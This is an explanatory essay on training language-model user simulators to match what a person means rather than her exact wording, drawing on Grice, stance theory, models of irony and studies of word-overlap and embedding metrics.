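# Imitating a person's wording versus modelling what the person means: stance, tone and the limits of matching ground-truth replies

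## Training a model to reply as a particular person would

A user simulator is a language model that writes what a human user would say in a given context. It can imitate users in general or one particular person, using that person's earlier comments or messages as a guide. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how older simulators relied on hand-written rules and statistics. Current ones produce free text, such as a comment under a news video, an answer to an email or the next message to a chatbot. Like all language models, they assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draw one token after another.

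### What simulated users are for

Models that imitate people are used most heavily to test AI assistants. Real people are slow and expensive, so when developers test an assistant that books flights or handles returns, a second language model plays the customer. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, describe simulators as a training environment too, in which an assistant practises long conversations and collects rewards. The choice of simulator affects how well the assistant performs. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained the same agent twice, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with their own simulator, then tested both versions with nine simulated users that neither had encountered. The mean score was 26.1 for the version trained with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 for the other.

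Other uses depend on the reactions themselves. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest that policymakers and writers could see how people will react to a policy or an article while they can still change it. They also hope for uses in psychology and the study of social behaviour. A comment that matches a constituent's style exactly but takes the wrong side is of little use to a policymaker.

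### When the simulated user is easier than the real one

Poor imitation of a person causes problems in τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. One language model acts as the agent and has tools, a database and a rulebook. The user is usually another language model, with instructions such as to return an air purifier or add three bags to a booking. A run succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the expected state and the agent has given the user all the information the task requires.

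Phan and colleagues used the same agent throughout, a GPT-5.5 model, and changed only who played the user. They report that the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, and in 82.4 to 84.4% when frontier models played the user. When two small models with no training for the role played the user, the agent's success rate was 16.0 and 14.9 points lower than with real users.

Part of the gap of about twenty points may come from a stronger agent rather than easier users. Zhou and colleagues got the same 63.6% figure from 451 crowd workers who played the customer, but their agent was the older GPT-5.2. The human behaviour scores in the two papers also agree to within rounding. If the human conversations are the same ones, which seems likely, then the stronger agent explains some of the gap. The effect is somewhat smaller but still present in Zhou and colleagues' own comparison,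 which used GPT-5.2 throughout. There, the agent scored 77.8% with the most lenient simulated users, about fourteen points above the human figure.

Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", and their transcripts show why. When the agent asked for a customer's details, one worker typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later "I am not sure". That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, supplied everything in complete, polite sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained an expression like "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of the workers' turns. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of the workers' messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

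Some of the errors lower the agent's score. It fell below the human figure with four models specially trained for user simulation or human-like talk, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following a complicated role rather than to realism. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a separate check with GPT-4o as the agent. Changing the simulated user moved its success rate on the shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also gave 18 of the tasks to people. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. The second result is partly built in, because a rate of zero can only rise, but the first is harder to dismiss.

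These results are not evidence against learning from real replies, because the frontier models compared were general-purpose assistants prompted to act as a customer. Training on what people actually wrote is the obvious remedy, and the dispute is over what a model should learn from it.

### Learning from one real reply

Each training example in the data that Wu and colleagues assembled contains a profile of a person, a context, and the ground-truth reply, which is what that person actually wrote in that context. The context might be the transcript of a BBC or CNN video, a Reddit post about a family quarrel, or a thread of business emails. To make the profile, a language model reads up to twenty of the person's earliest replies and lists the person's interests, values, any demographic facts they have stated, and writing habits, including typical length and most frequent words. The simulator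 therefore has a description of the person's style before it writes a reply. The dataset contains about 216,000 replies by 26,000 people.

The usual way to learn from such an example is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives the profile and the context, then the real reply one token at a time, and at each step training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that the person wrote next. Suppose the reply was "bad idea", and the model gave "bad" a probability of 0.02 and "idea", coming after "bad", a probability of 0.5. The whole reply then has probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, here −3.9 − 0.7 = −4.6, and this number is the reply's log-likelihood. SFT maximises the total over all training examples:

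$$\sum_{(p,x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid p, x, y_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the profile, $x$ the context, $y_t$ the $t$-th token of the real reply, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. Only the person's own tokens enter the sum. It has no separate term for what the reply means, and whether meaning comes along anyway is a large part of the dispute.

SFT that aims to reproduce ground-truth replies is called response imitation, and it is very effective at that goal. Naous and colleagues measured how well models predicted real users' messages to ChatGPT, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally probable tokens the model is choosing among. A 27-billion-parameter assistant model instructed to act as a user had a perplexity of 15.26, while a base model of the same family and size had a perplexity of 3.30 after SFT on real messages.

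In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own replies, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. A matching reward measures how closely the generated reply resembles the ground-truth reply, in wording or in content.

The scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model given written grading instructions. Wu and colleagues tell theirs to identify one to three key points in the ground-truth reply, rate from 0 to 1 how well the generated reply reflects each, average the ratings, and subtract a penalty for irrelevant or unsupported additions. For example, the key points of a real reply might be that the person disagrees with a policy and that she mocks it. A generated reply of "bad idea" might then score 1.0 for the disagreement and 0.2 for the mockery, or 0.6 overall. The judge has to infer what the person meant from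 only the context and her reply, and if it gets this wrong, the reward is wrong too.

Turning rewards into changes in the model is the job of an algorithm, and the one that recurs in this literature is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It samples several replies to the same prompt (four, in Wu and colleagues' training) and grades them on a curve. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, write out the step. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

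$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of reply $i$, $\bar{r}$ the group's average and $s$ its standard deviation. Rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 average 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the four advantages $A_i$ come to roughly 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. The update makes the first reply more probable and the last two less so, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. Four replies with equal rewards teach nothing, even if all four are excellent.

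SFT trains the model to reproduce the person's exact words. Reinforcement learning can instead use those words to score the model's replies, and the designer of the score can choose to ignore some differences in wording.

### The case against imitation, in five premises

Someone who disagrees with a newly announced policy might comment "not a good start", "bad idea" with an emoji or two, or, sarcastically, "well, what a promising start". The phrases come from Wu and colleagues. All three express the same stance, disagreement, but the third differs in tone. Wu and colleagues worry that a model trained on comments like the second may come to use more emojis and more words like "bad", and keep using them in reply to the next announcement, where the real person would have been sarcastic.

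Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A person's wording varies even when the person's stance does not.
2. An exact reply is therefore an unreliable training target.
3. A model that trains on exact replies learns surface habits, such as frequent emojis and negative words.
4. Those habits do not carry the person's stance and manner into new contexts.
5. So the target should be the states behind the reply, and not its wording.

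The "states" in the last step are latent states, which are short descriptions of something behind a reply that isn't directly observed, such as a stance, an emotion or a manner. In Wu and colleagues' formal statement of the task, a simulated reply should express the same latent states as the real one, with none missing and none added. A word-for-word match would do that, but they argue that such a match is usually out of reach because even the same person may not write the same thing twice.

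Different kinds of evidence are relevant to the five premises. The first is basically conceptual, because it assumes that a person's stance can stay the same while the wording changes. How much people vary in practice is a separate, empirical question. Wang and colleagues describe more variation than the premise requires. They call the next user turn "one-to-many", meaning that the same person at the same point in a conversation might accept an answer or correct it, so what the person is doing can change along with the words.

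Premise 2 is mathematical, so surveying commenters can't settle it. Once we treat a reply as one draw from many possible replies, we can assess the premise by working out what a given objective rewards and which model would score best on it.

Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and neither follows from premise 2. A model can still learn the right lesson from an unreliable target if it sees enough examples, just as many readings from a noisy thermometer can give a good average. Testing the premises requires training models on real replies and checking what they learn, including in contexts that the training data did not contain. Wu and colleagues illustrate the worry with a fine-tuned model that has learned a user's fondness for emojis but misses the main points of her real reply, and they support it with benchmark comparisons.

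Premise 5 is also conceptual. It depends on what should count as replying as a particular person would, which may differ between a policymaker's purposes and a chatbot developer's. It also assumes that the states can be recovered, in practice from text alone.

Other groups have adopted premise 5 in one form or another. In *OmniSimulator* (2026) it appears as an equation, in which a user's next action depends on a hidden state (fatigue, emotion, a passing mood for quick decisions) that no log records:

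$$p(y \mid H, x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid H)$$

with $H$ the user's history, $x$ the present situation, $z$ the hidden state and $y$ the response. Naous and colleagues have their simulator write a private verdict on the assistant before each message, and Phan and colleagues train partly on users' own reports of why they wrote what they wrote. Both groups cite HumanLM, so this is uptake more than independent confirmation. Both also keep the real reply as a training target next to the states, and Wu and colleagues themselves reward the finished reply as well as the states behind it. In practice premise 5 has meant adding a target, and the words that people wrote are still in the training.

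## Wording, literal meaning, intent, stance and tone

The argument against imitation relies on a difference between what people write and what they mean, but "what they mean" covers several things. Each notion below describes a different aspect of the sarcastic commenter's "well, what a promising start".

| Notion | Definition | In this comment |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The exact text | "well, what a promising start" |
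| Literal meaning | What the words say by the conventions of the language | The start was promising |
| Communicative intent | What the writer means to convey or bring about | To let readers know that she thinks it began badly |
| Stance | The position she takes towards something | Against the policy |
| Manner | How she puts the stance across | Indirectly, through sarcasm |
| Surface style | Writing habits such as emojis, length and punctuation | Short, lower case, no emoji |
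| Emotion | What she feels | Irritation, or possibly amusement |
| Tone | The attitude and emotional colour that a reader takes from it | Mocking |

Anyone can check the wording. The stance and the intent take some inference, and the emotion is close to a guess.

### What the words mean and what the speaker means

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean", which he calls natural and nonnatural. Spots that mean measles are an example of natural meaning, and they can't mean measles if the patient doesn't have it. Three rings on a bus bell are an example of nonnatural meaning, because they mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake. Somebody means something by the sign only in the nonnatural case.

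In Grice's account of nonnatural meaning, a person means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience by means of their recognising that intention, and what she meant is the effect she intended. Intending to make someone believe something is not enough. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect B hasn't told the detective anything. Nor is it enough for the audience to notice the intention, because noticing it must help produce the effect. Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he took the person showing it to be informing him of something and not just doodling.

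What a speaker means, in Grice's sense, doesn't include the further effects she hopes to have. If a commenter writes "bad idea" to tell readers that she objects, and hopes that they will then complain to their representative, Grice would not count that hope as part of what she meant. Communicative intent is slightly wider because it includes what she wants to bring about, so a simulator could get her message right but still be wrong about her purpose.

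*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) separates what a speaker says, her literal meaning, from what she "implicates", or suggests without saying. What she says is close to the conventional meaning of her words, but a listener still needs some context to understand it. To know what someone has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a listener must know who "he" is, what time the speaker is talking about, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a workshop tool.

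Grice's best-known example of implicature is a reference for a candidate for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the candidate's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The teacher knows the candidate's work, knows that the reader wants to hear about it, and would not have written at all if he didn't want to help. The reader can therefore infer that the teacher thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it down. This reasoning relies on what Grice calls the Cooperative Principle, the expectation that people's contributions will suit the purpose of the conversation. He spells it out in maxims about giving enough information and being truthful, relevant and clear. A speaker can break a maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for another message, and on Grice's account irony breaks the maxim of truthfulness in this way.

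A speaker can often cancel an implicature, which helps distinguish it from literal meaning. "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that she is not his wife or his mother, but the speaker can add "his mother, in fact" without contradicting herself. Implicatures can also be vague. When someone says of a friend who works at a bank that he "hasn't been to prison yet", the suggestion may be that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are dishonest. Grice accepts that when several explanations fit, what the speaker implicated may be indeterminate. A short description of someone's intent can therefore be more definite than the intent was.

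These distinctions handle the two simplest hard cases. Under a report about a new bus lane, a cyclist and a driver might both write "just what this street needed". The wording and the literal meaning are the same, but the intents are opposite. Conversely, the teacher could have written that the candidate "rarely missed a tutorial", or praised his handwriting, and the reader would have drawn the same conclusion. Part of this second case is covered by Grice's term "nondetachable", which applies to an implicature to the extent that a speaker can't get rid of it by saying the same thing in other words. Where that holds, the wording can change without changing the intent, as the first premise of the argument requires.

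### The message before the words

In *Speaking* (1989), the psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposes an order for the events in a speaker's head, which Grice's analysis of meaning does not address. In Levelt's model, a "conceptualizer" first works out what to convey and produces a preverbal message. A "formulator" then finds the words, arranges them grammatically and retrieves their sounds, and an "articulator" pronounces the result. Speakers also monitor their own speech and correct it. The stages overlap, so a person can start a sentence before planning its end, but each piece of the message comes before its wording.

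Wu and colleagues cite Levelt to support their claim that states such as stance and emotion are generally present when someone produces a reply, even if they show only weakly in the text. Levelt's model does include a preverbal message, which exists before the words and could serve as a target. But this message is much more detailed than a label like "disagrees with the policy", since the formulator uses it to choose words. "Not a good start" and "bad idea" probably come from different messages, one about how something began and the other about whether to do it at all. They share a stance, which is further from the words than Levelt's message is. The model is also about speech, whereas someone writing a comment can reread it and change her mind about what to say.

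### Stance, and why it is not sentiment

Linguists have no agreed definition of stance. Englebretson, in *Stancetaking in Discourse* (2007), observes that some use the word for what others call subjectivity or evaluation. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) compares definitions from several fields, including "epistemic" stance, meaning how certain speakers are of what they assert. The most useful account for replies to a post or a policy is John Du Bois's chapter "The stance triangle", in the volume Englebretson edited.

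The corners of the triangle are the speaker, another person in the conversation, and the object that concerns them both. Du Bois sums up a stance in the first person: "I evaluate something, and thereby position myself, and thereby align with you." In one of his recordings, Sam says "I don't like those" and Angela answers "I don't either". Angela evaluates the same things, positions herself as someone who dislikes them, and aligns with Sam. The word "either" marks the alignment. Without it, her answer would sound odd, although her opinion would be the same. Alignment comes in degrees. When Ken says that he would love to go to Nicaragua, Lenore says "yeah" with a falling intonation. A second later Joanne says "yeah" with a rising one, which leaves some doubt about whether Joanne agrees.

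On this account, the word "disagreement" only partly describes a stance. To interpret a stance, people need to know who is taking it, what it is about, and which earlier stance it responds to. In Du Bois's data, speakers call both a weekend and a hibiscus drink "great", but the stances differ because they are about different things. A comment under a news video might disagree with the minister, the reporter or the previous commenter. A judge that credits a simulated reply for disagreeing, without checking with whom and about what, has compared only part of the stance.

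Du Bois also defines stance as a public act, whereas the stance that user simulators are supposed to learn is a latent state behind the reply. The two usually agree, but they differ in an example from Wu and colleagues, in which a person who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. They use it to separate values, which are what someone cares about, from stance, which is the position she takes in a particular social situation. In Grice's terms, a parent who does this both says that Santa exists and means it, because she intends the child to believe it on her word. She isn't being ironic, since an ironic speaker expects the listener to see that she doesn't believe her own words, and the parent hopes the child won't see this.

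So the parent believes one thing but publicly supports another, and a simulator that predicts a truthful answer because she "values honesty" would get her reply wrong. Predicting her reply requires knowing her public stance, while a policymaker who wants to know what constituents really think would need her belief.

Sentiment is easier to separate from stance, because researchers have labelled the same texts for both. In *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, a competition set by Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016), programs received a tweet and a target, such as a politician or the legalisation of abortion, and had to decide whether the writer favoured the target, opposed it, or did neither as far as one could tell. A companion paper, *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), describes a second round of labelling, in which people saw only the tweet and marked its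 language as positive, negative or neutral.

Stance and sentiment labels can differ because stance depends on the target. The tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" praises Bush, and a reader can infer that the writer is against Donald Trump. Another tweet, which says that pregnant women are more than walking incubators and have rights too, is favourable if the target is legalising abortion and unfavourable if the target is the pro-life movement. Negative language can also support a target, because the labelling instructions count an attack on someone else as support whenever a reader can infer support from it. A furious tweet about politicians who ignored the melting ice would be negative in sentiment but in favour of "Climate Change is a Real Concern", one of the five targets.

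Mohammad and colleagues found that knowing a tweet's sentiment helped to classify its stance but was not enough. Automatic systems were markedly better at classifying sentiment than stance on the same tweets. When the tweet's opinion was about something other than the target, their classifier did little better than always guessing the most common answer. A simulator that had learned only to sound negative about policies could therefore match a person's sentiment but get their stance wrong.

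Words still give some evidence of stance. In *Interactional Stancetaking in Online Forums*, Kiesling, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2018) labelled 68 Reddit threads for three dimensions of stance: affect, alignment and investment (roughly, how strongly the writer stands behind what she says). They could predict all three with moderate accuracy from the words in a comment, ignoring their order. A model that learns which words a person uses is therefore likely to learn something about her stances too.

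### Manner, style, tone and emotion

Wu and colleagues use "communication" for the category labelled "manner" in the table. It covers whether someone responds directly or indirectly, asserts things or gives evidence, and answers or asks questions. They distinguish this from "surface-level language use", such as a fondness for emojis. The distinction is clear in easy cases, since people can be sarcastic with or without emojis.

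Features such as sarcasm and punctuation can't be sorted by type into manner and surface style, because the same feature can be either. Grice's treatment of frowning suggests counting a feature as part of the manner if the writer means readers to notice it and draw a conclusion, and as surface style otherwise. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, as spots are of measles. A deliberate frown, which the person wants others to recognise as deliberate, means something in his second sense. Lower case from someone who always types that way is like the spontaneous frown, and may show only that she writes on her phone. But if a colleague who normally sends long, cheerful paragraphs answers a proposal with "Fine.", she may well expect people to notice the brevity and the full stop.

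To apply this test, a reader has to know how the person usually writes. If someone answers every email with "Fine.", the reply conveys only assent. A simulator that has learned nothing about a person's surface style can't detect when she departs from it, and will also miss some of her manner. This is a reason to learn people's writing habits, even for someone who cares only about intent.

Emotion is what the writer feels, while tone is what a reader takes from the text. A furious customer may send a cold, correct email, and the reader will notice the coldness but never learn of the fury. Emotion also varies independently of stance. Wu and colleagues give the example of two people who disagree with the same policy, one of them outraged and the other worried. A minister might be able to reassure the worried person but not the outraged one. In sarcasm, a pleasant emotion can accompany a hostile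 stance because, as Mohammad and colleagues note, people may enjoy mocking something they have a negative attitude towards.

Du Bois would set the boundary of stance slightly differently, because he treats "I'm glad" as a way of positioning oneself. On his account, the feelings a speaker displays are part of her stance. This fits what a reader can observe, but it can't describe the furious customer, who feels one thing and displays another.

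### When the wording is part of the message

Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, a person can't change her wording without losing part of what she expresses. Someone who uses a slur instead of the neutral name refers to the same people but also expresses contempt. An in-joke reminds a friend of something they went through together, while a paraphrase gives only the information. If a manager who is usually blunt writes "I wonder whether you might possibly reconsider", the politeness is a warning. A model that kept the literal meaning but changed the words would lose the contempt, the reminder or the warning.

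Some of Grice's own examples support this objection. Someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" is committed to the bravery following from the nationality. Someone who says "and" instead of "therefore" is not. Grice calls this a conventional implicature because it comes from the meaning of a particular word. He also imagines a reviewer who writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" instead of "Miss X sang". The only apparent reason for the longer version is to suggest that the singing was dreadful. And two adults who talk obscurely in front of a child may be telling each other to keep the matter from him. Grice lists "Be polite" as a further maxim that can produce implicatures, and he makes an exception to nondetachability where the manner of expression contributes to the implicature.

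A stronger version of the objection is that no two phrasings convey exactly the same thing, because choosing some words means rejecting others. "Not a good start" leaves room for improvement and "bad idea" doesn't, so Wu and colleagues' pair of equivalent phrases is not quite equivalent. But a writer doesn't necessarily intend every difference that a careful reader can find. A commenter might type "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next, and say, if asked, that she meant the same thing.

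The first premise holds, since a person's stance can stay the same while her wording changes. Even the blunt manager could have made the same objection in other words. But it doesn't follow that wording can be ignored, and the fifth premise, in its strict form, depends on that inference. Part of a person's intent may lie in why she chose these words over her usual ones, so intent can't be treated as whatever remains once the wording is removed.

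A description of a latent state can often include that reason. "Signals displeasure by being unusually formal" would describe the manager's email, and many other formal sentences would have signalled the same thing. For the slur, the description would have to record the contempt, which fewer words would convey. For the in-joke, it would have to quote the phrase, because no other phrase would work. How much the wording matters depends on how many alternatives the person would have accepted. Most comments on a news video probably have many, while messages between old friends have fewer. A judge without the context for the joke could give a paraphrase full marks.

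## Sarcasm and directness: one stance, two ways of putting it

A commenter who objects to a policy can write "bad idea", or she can write "well, what a promising start" and rely on readers to see that she means the opposite. *Are Word Embedding-based Features Useful for Sarcasm Detection?* (2016) defines sarcasm as verbal irony that expresses contempt or ridicule, so an account of irony should explain how readers infer disapproval from "promising".

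### Three accounts of irony

Grice argues that irony blatantly breaks the maxim of truthfulness, so readers look for another message, most naturally the opposite of what the commenter wrote. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, repeat the objections that Grice doesn't explain in detail how a listener gets from the broken maxim to that particular message, or why it would ever be rational to say the opposite of the truth.

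Blatant falsehood also isn't enough for irony. According to Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, an ironic speaker also communicates an attitude towards the false statement. If a man walks past a shop with its shutters down and says "look, that shop is open", without any sign of such an attitude, his companion will be puzzled and won't hear sarcasm. Some sarcasm doesn't reverse the literal meaning either, as when someone tells a bad comedian that he could find work as a garbage man anywhere and doesn't mean that he couldn't.

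Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's echoic account supplies the missing attitude. As *The pragmatics of verbal irony* (Wilson, 2006) summarises it, the speaker echoes a thought or utterance that she attributes to someone and tacitly dissociates herself from it. "Promising" might echo the minister's own word or what the minister's supporters were hoping. The account also covers the shop example, where the same remark would be sarcastic if the companion had insisted all morning that the shop would be open.

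The usual complaint about the echoic account of irony is that often nobody can say whose thought the speaker is echoing. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, answer two critics who raise this objection, one of whom calls it the "vagueness of the echoed source", and they maintain that irony is always echoic. In their view, a speaker can echo a norm that someone has violated, such as the expectation that policies should begin well, as well as something a person said. This covers many more cases, but almost any positive remark corresponds to some hope or norm, so it is hard to think of an ironic remark that would count against the account.

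On Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig's pretence account (1984), the commenter pretends to be the sort of person who would sincerely call this a promising start, and expects readers to see through the act and recognise the mockery. This fits the way people put on a voice when they are being sarcastic, and the "well" in the comment may be a written version of that. But the man outside the shop could also be pretending to be someone who thinks it is open, and his remark would still fail unless somebody had thought it was. Currie (2008), in *Écho et feintise*, defends a narrower version, in which the speaker pretends to have a defective perspective. That may not exclude the shop example, since taking a shuttered shop for an open one is a defective perspective too. Popa-Wyatt (2014) combines the two ideas, so that the pretended view can caricature one that somebody really holds or might hold.

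On all three accounts, the commenter opposes the policy, but they differ over what else she conveys. If she is echoing the minister, she is also mocking the minister, which "bad idea" doesn't do. A label such as "disagrees with the policy, sarcastically" would then leave out who she is mocking.

### A listener who asks what the speaker wants to get across

Yus (2016) argues that listeners also have to recognise the speaker's feelings about whatever she is echoing. Kao and Goodman's mathematical model also focuses on the speaker's feelings, but it doesn't include echoing. In their example, Ann and a friend see bright sunshine through a window, and Ann says "The weather is terrible!" The model is meant to explain why the friend concludes that Ann is enjoying the weather.

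The weather's state $s$ is terrible, bad, neutral, good or amazing. Ann's feelings $A$ have two dimensions, valence (whether she is pleased or displeased) and arousal (whether she is worked up or calm). Her remark addresses a question $q$. She may want to tell her friend what the weather is like, whether she is pleased, or how worked up she is.

Ann chooses her words by imagining a literal listener, who believes whatever she says about the weather. The usefulness of an utterance $u$ to her is

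$$U(u \mid s, A, q) = \log \sum_{s', A'} \delta_{q(s,A)=q(s',A')}\, L_{\text{literal}}(s', A' \mid u)$$

The symbol $\delta$ equals 1 for every combination of weather and feelings that gives the right answer to her question, and 0 for the others. The sum is therefore the probability that the literal listener gets that answer right, whatever else the listener gets wrong. Ann then picks an utterance with probability

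$$S(u \mid s, A, q) \propto e^{\lambda U(u \mid s, A, q)}$$

where a higher $\lambda$ makes her more likely to choose the most useful one. The real listener, her friend, knows that Ann chooses in this way but doesn't know which question she has in mind, and so adds up the possibilities:

$$L_{\text{pragmatic}}(s, A \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P(A \mid s) \sum_q P(q)\, S(u \mid s, A, q)$$

$P(s)$ is what the friend believed about the weather before Ann spoke, and $P(A \mid s)$ is how people usually feel about such weather.

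An example with invented numbers shows where the irony comes from. Suppose people are worked up with probability 0.8 about terrible or amazing weather, 0.5 about bad or good weather, and 0.2 about neutral weather. The probability that they are pleased is 0.1 for terrible weather, 0.2 for bad, 0.5 for neutral, 0.8 for good and 0.9 for amazing. Ann is delighted by the sunshine, and $\lambda$ is 1, the value that Kao and Goodman fitted.

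- If she wants to describe the weather, she never says "terrible".
- If she wants to show that she is pleased, she says it with probability 0.1/2.5 = 0.04.
- If she wants to show how worked up she is, "terrible" serves as well as "amazing", and she picks it with probability 0.8/2.8 = 0.29.

Kao and Goodman's fitted weights for the three questions are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives "terrible" a total probability of about 0.13. If Ann is instead upset and worked up about terrible weather, the same calculation gives 0.52, so the word alone favours terrible weather by about four to one. But the friend can see the sun. If the friend starts out thinking amazing weather is twenty times as likely as terrible weather, the odds are nearly five to one that Ann is delighted.

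Without arousal, the ironic reading disappears. If the only questions are the weather and Ann's valence, with equal weights, "terrible" favours terrible weather by 34 to one, which outweighs the view from the window. Similarly, in Kao and Goodman's simulations, the model with valence alone could interpret exaggeration but took "terrible" literally on a beautiful day. Adding arousal produced the ironic reading. Ann's words still affected the interpretation, because in the same sunshine the model took "The weather is ok" to mean that the weather was neutral.

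To test the model, Kao and Goodman first showed 49 people nine photographs of sunny, cloudy, and rainy or snowy weather. They judged how Ann would rate the weather in each photograph and how likely she was to feel each of seven emotions. These answers supplied the model's prior probabilities. Then 59 people saw the same photographs with a remark by Ann, and judged how ironic she was being, what she really thought of the weather and how she felt. "The weather is terrible" got an average irony rating of 0.90 with one of the sunny photographs and 0.15 with one of the rainy or snowy ones.

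The table shows how closely several versions of the model tracked people's interpretations, as correlations.

| What the model uses | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's literal words only | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| The photograph only | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Both, with valence but no arousal | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Both, with valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Estimated ceiling, given noise in the data | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

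The full model does best, and on valence it is as good as the data allow, although Kao and Goodman chose its three free parameters to fit these same judgements. The model in the second row, which uses only the photograph and nothing Ann says, does nearly as well on the weather, and far better than one that interprets her words literally. Readers of online comments have no such photograph. They have to rely on what they know about the commenter, the policy and the earlier comments, and without that knowledge they have only the words.

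Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, drop the speaker's feelings and instead give the listener a list of rhetorical strategies, here "literal" and "irony":

$$P(m \mid c, u) = \sum_r P(m \mid c, u, r)\, P(r \mid c, u)$$

where $m$ is the intended meaning, $c$ the context and $r$ the strategy. On the weather data its average error was 0.123, against 0.128 for their version of Kao and Goodman's model. That is a small difference, especially as the new model learned part of its behaviour from the human interpretations and took people's irony ratings as an input. On a second dataset, about exaggerated prices, the older approach was slightly ahead.

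The formula is useful here mainly because it has separate variables for what someone means and how they say it. A user simulator has to get both right. It also has to predict when a particular person will choose irony, which requires something like Kao and Goodman's account of why people use it.

### How word overlap ranks the replies

Token F1 is a common way to score how closely one text matches another. Precision $P$ is the share of the generated reply's words that also occur in the real one, recall $R$ is the share of the real reply's words that occur in the generated one, and

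$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the ground-truth reply is the sarcastic "well, what a promising start", and punctuation is ignored. Sincere praise, "what a promising start", has four words, all of which appear in the ground-truth reply, so its precision is 1. The ground-truth reply has five words, so recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. "Not a good start" shares only "a" and "start" with the ground-truth reply, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44. "Bad idea" shares no words with it, so its F1 is 0.

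| Simulated reply | Token F1 | Same stance? | Same manner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what a promising start", sincerely | 0.89 | No | No |
| "not a good start" | 0.44 | Yes | No |
| "bad idea" | 0 | Yes | No |
| "oh good, another winner", sarcastically | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The reply with the opposite stance comes first. The only one that matches the commenter in both stance and manner ties for last.

Sarcasm is close to a worst case for word overlap, because it often borrows the words of the people it mocks. With blunt commenters, shared words are better evidence of a shared stance. SFT doesn't maximise token F1, and the context the model learns from may contain clues that the commenter is being sarcastic.

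### Do sentence embeddings fix the ranking?

An obvious fix is to compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists is used to measure how similar the texts are. Wu and colleagues report this measure as a more deterministic check on their LLM judge.

Embeddings recognise paraphrases that share few words, but they are much less reliable at identifying which side a text takes. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models rated the negation as more similar to the headline, and the ninth rated the two equally similar. Across a larger set of sentences, the models rated a very close paraphrase as more similar than the negation 77% of the time.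 When people had rated the alternative as only roughly equivalent, the models rated the negation as more similar in about half of the cases.

Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, describe the same weakness with opinions. Embedding models are good at grouping texts by topic but poor at separating opposing views on it. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested how well embeddings support stance detection. A baseline based only on which tokens a text contained was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Sentence-BERT, a widely used embedding model, and 83.7% for the best of the fourteen models. So the better embeddings do carry information about stance that single words don't, though ten points is a modest gain. That information may still have little weight when a program compares two texts. Cao improved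 the handling of negation just by giving more weight to some of the numbers already in the embedding, so in that case the information was there but had too little weight.

None of these three studies used sarcastic replies. The closest evidence concerns chatbots that must recognise what a customer wants. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) reports that embedding models place a request nearer to an explicit rejection of it than to a message that only implies the request. For example, a request to cancel a trip would be nearer to "I don't want to cancel my trip" than to "something has come up and I can't travel". A sarcastic comment also leaves the reader to infer its main point, so embedding models are likely to represent it poorly too.

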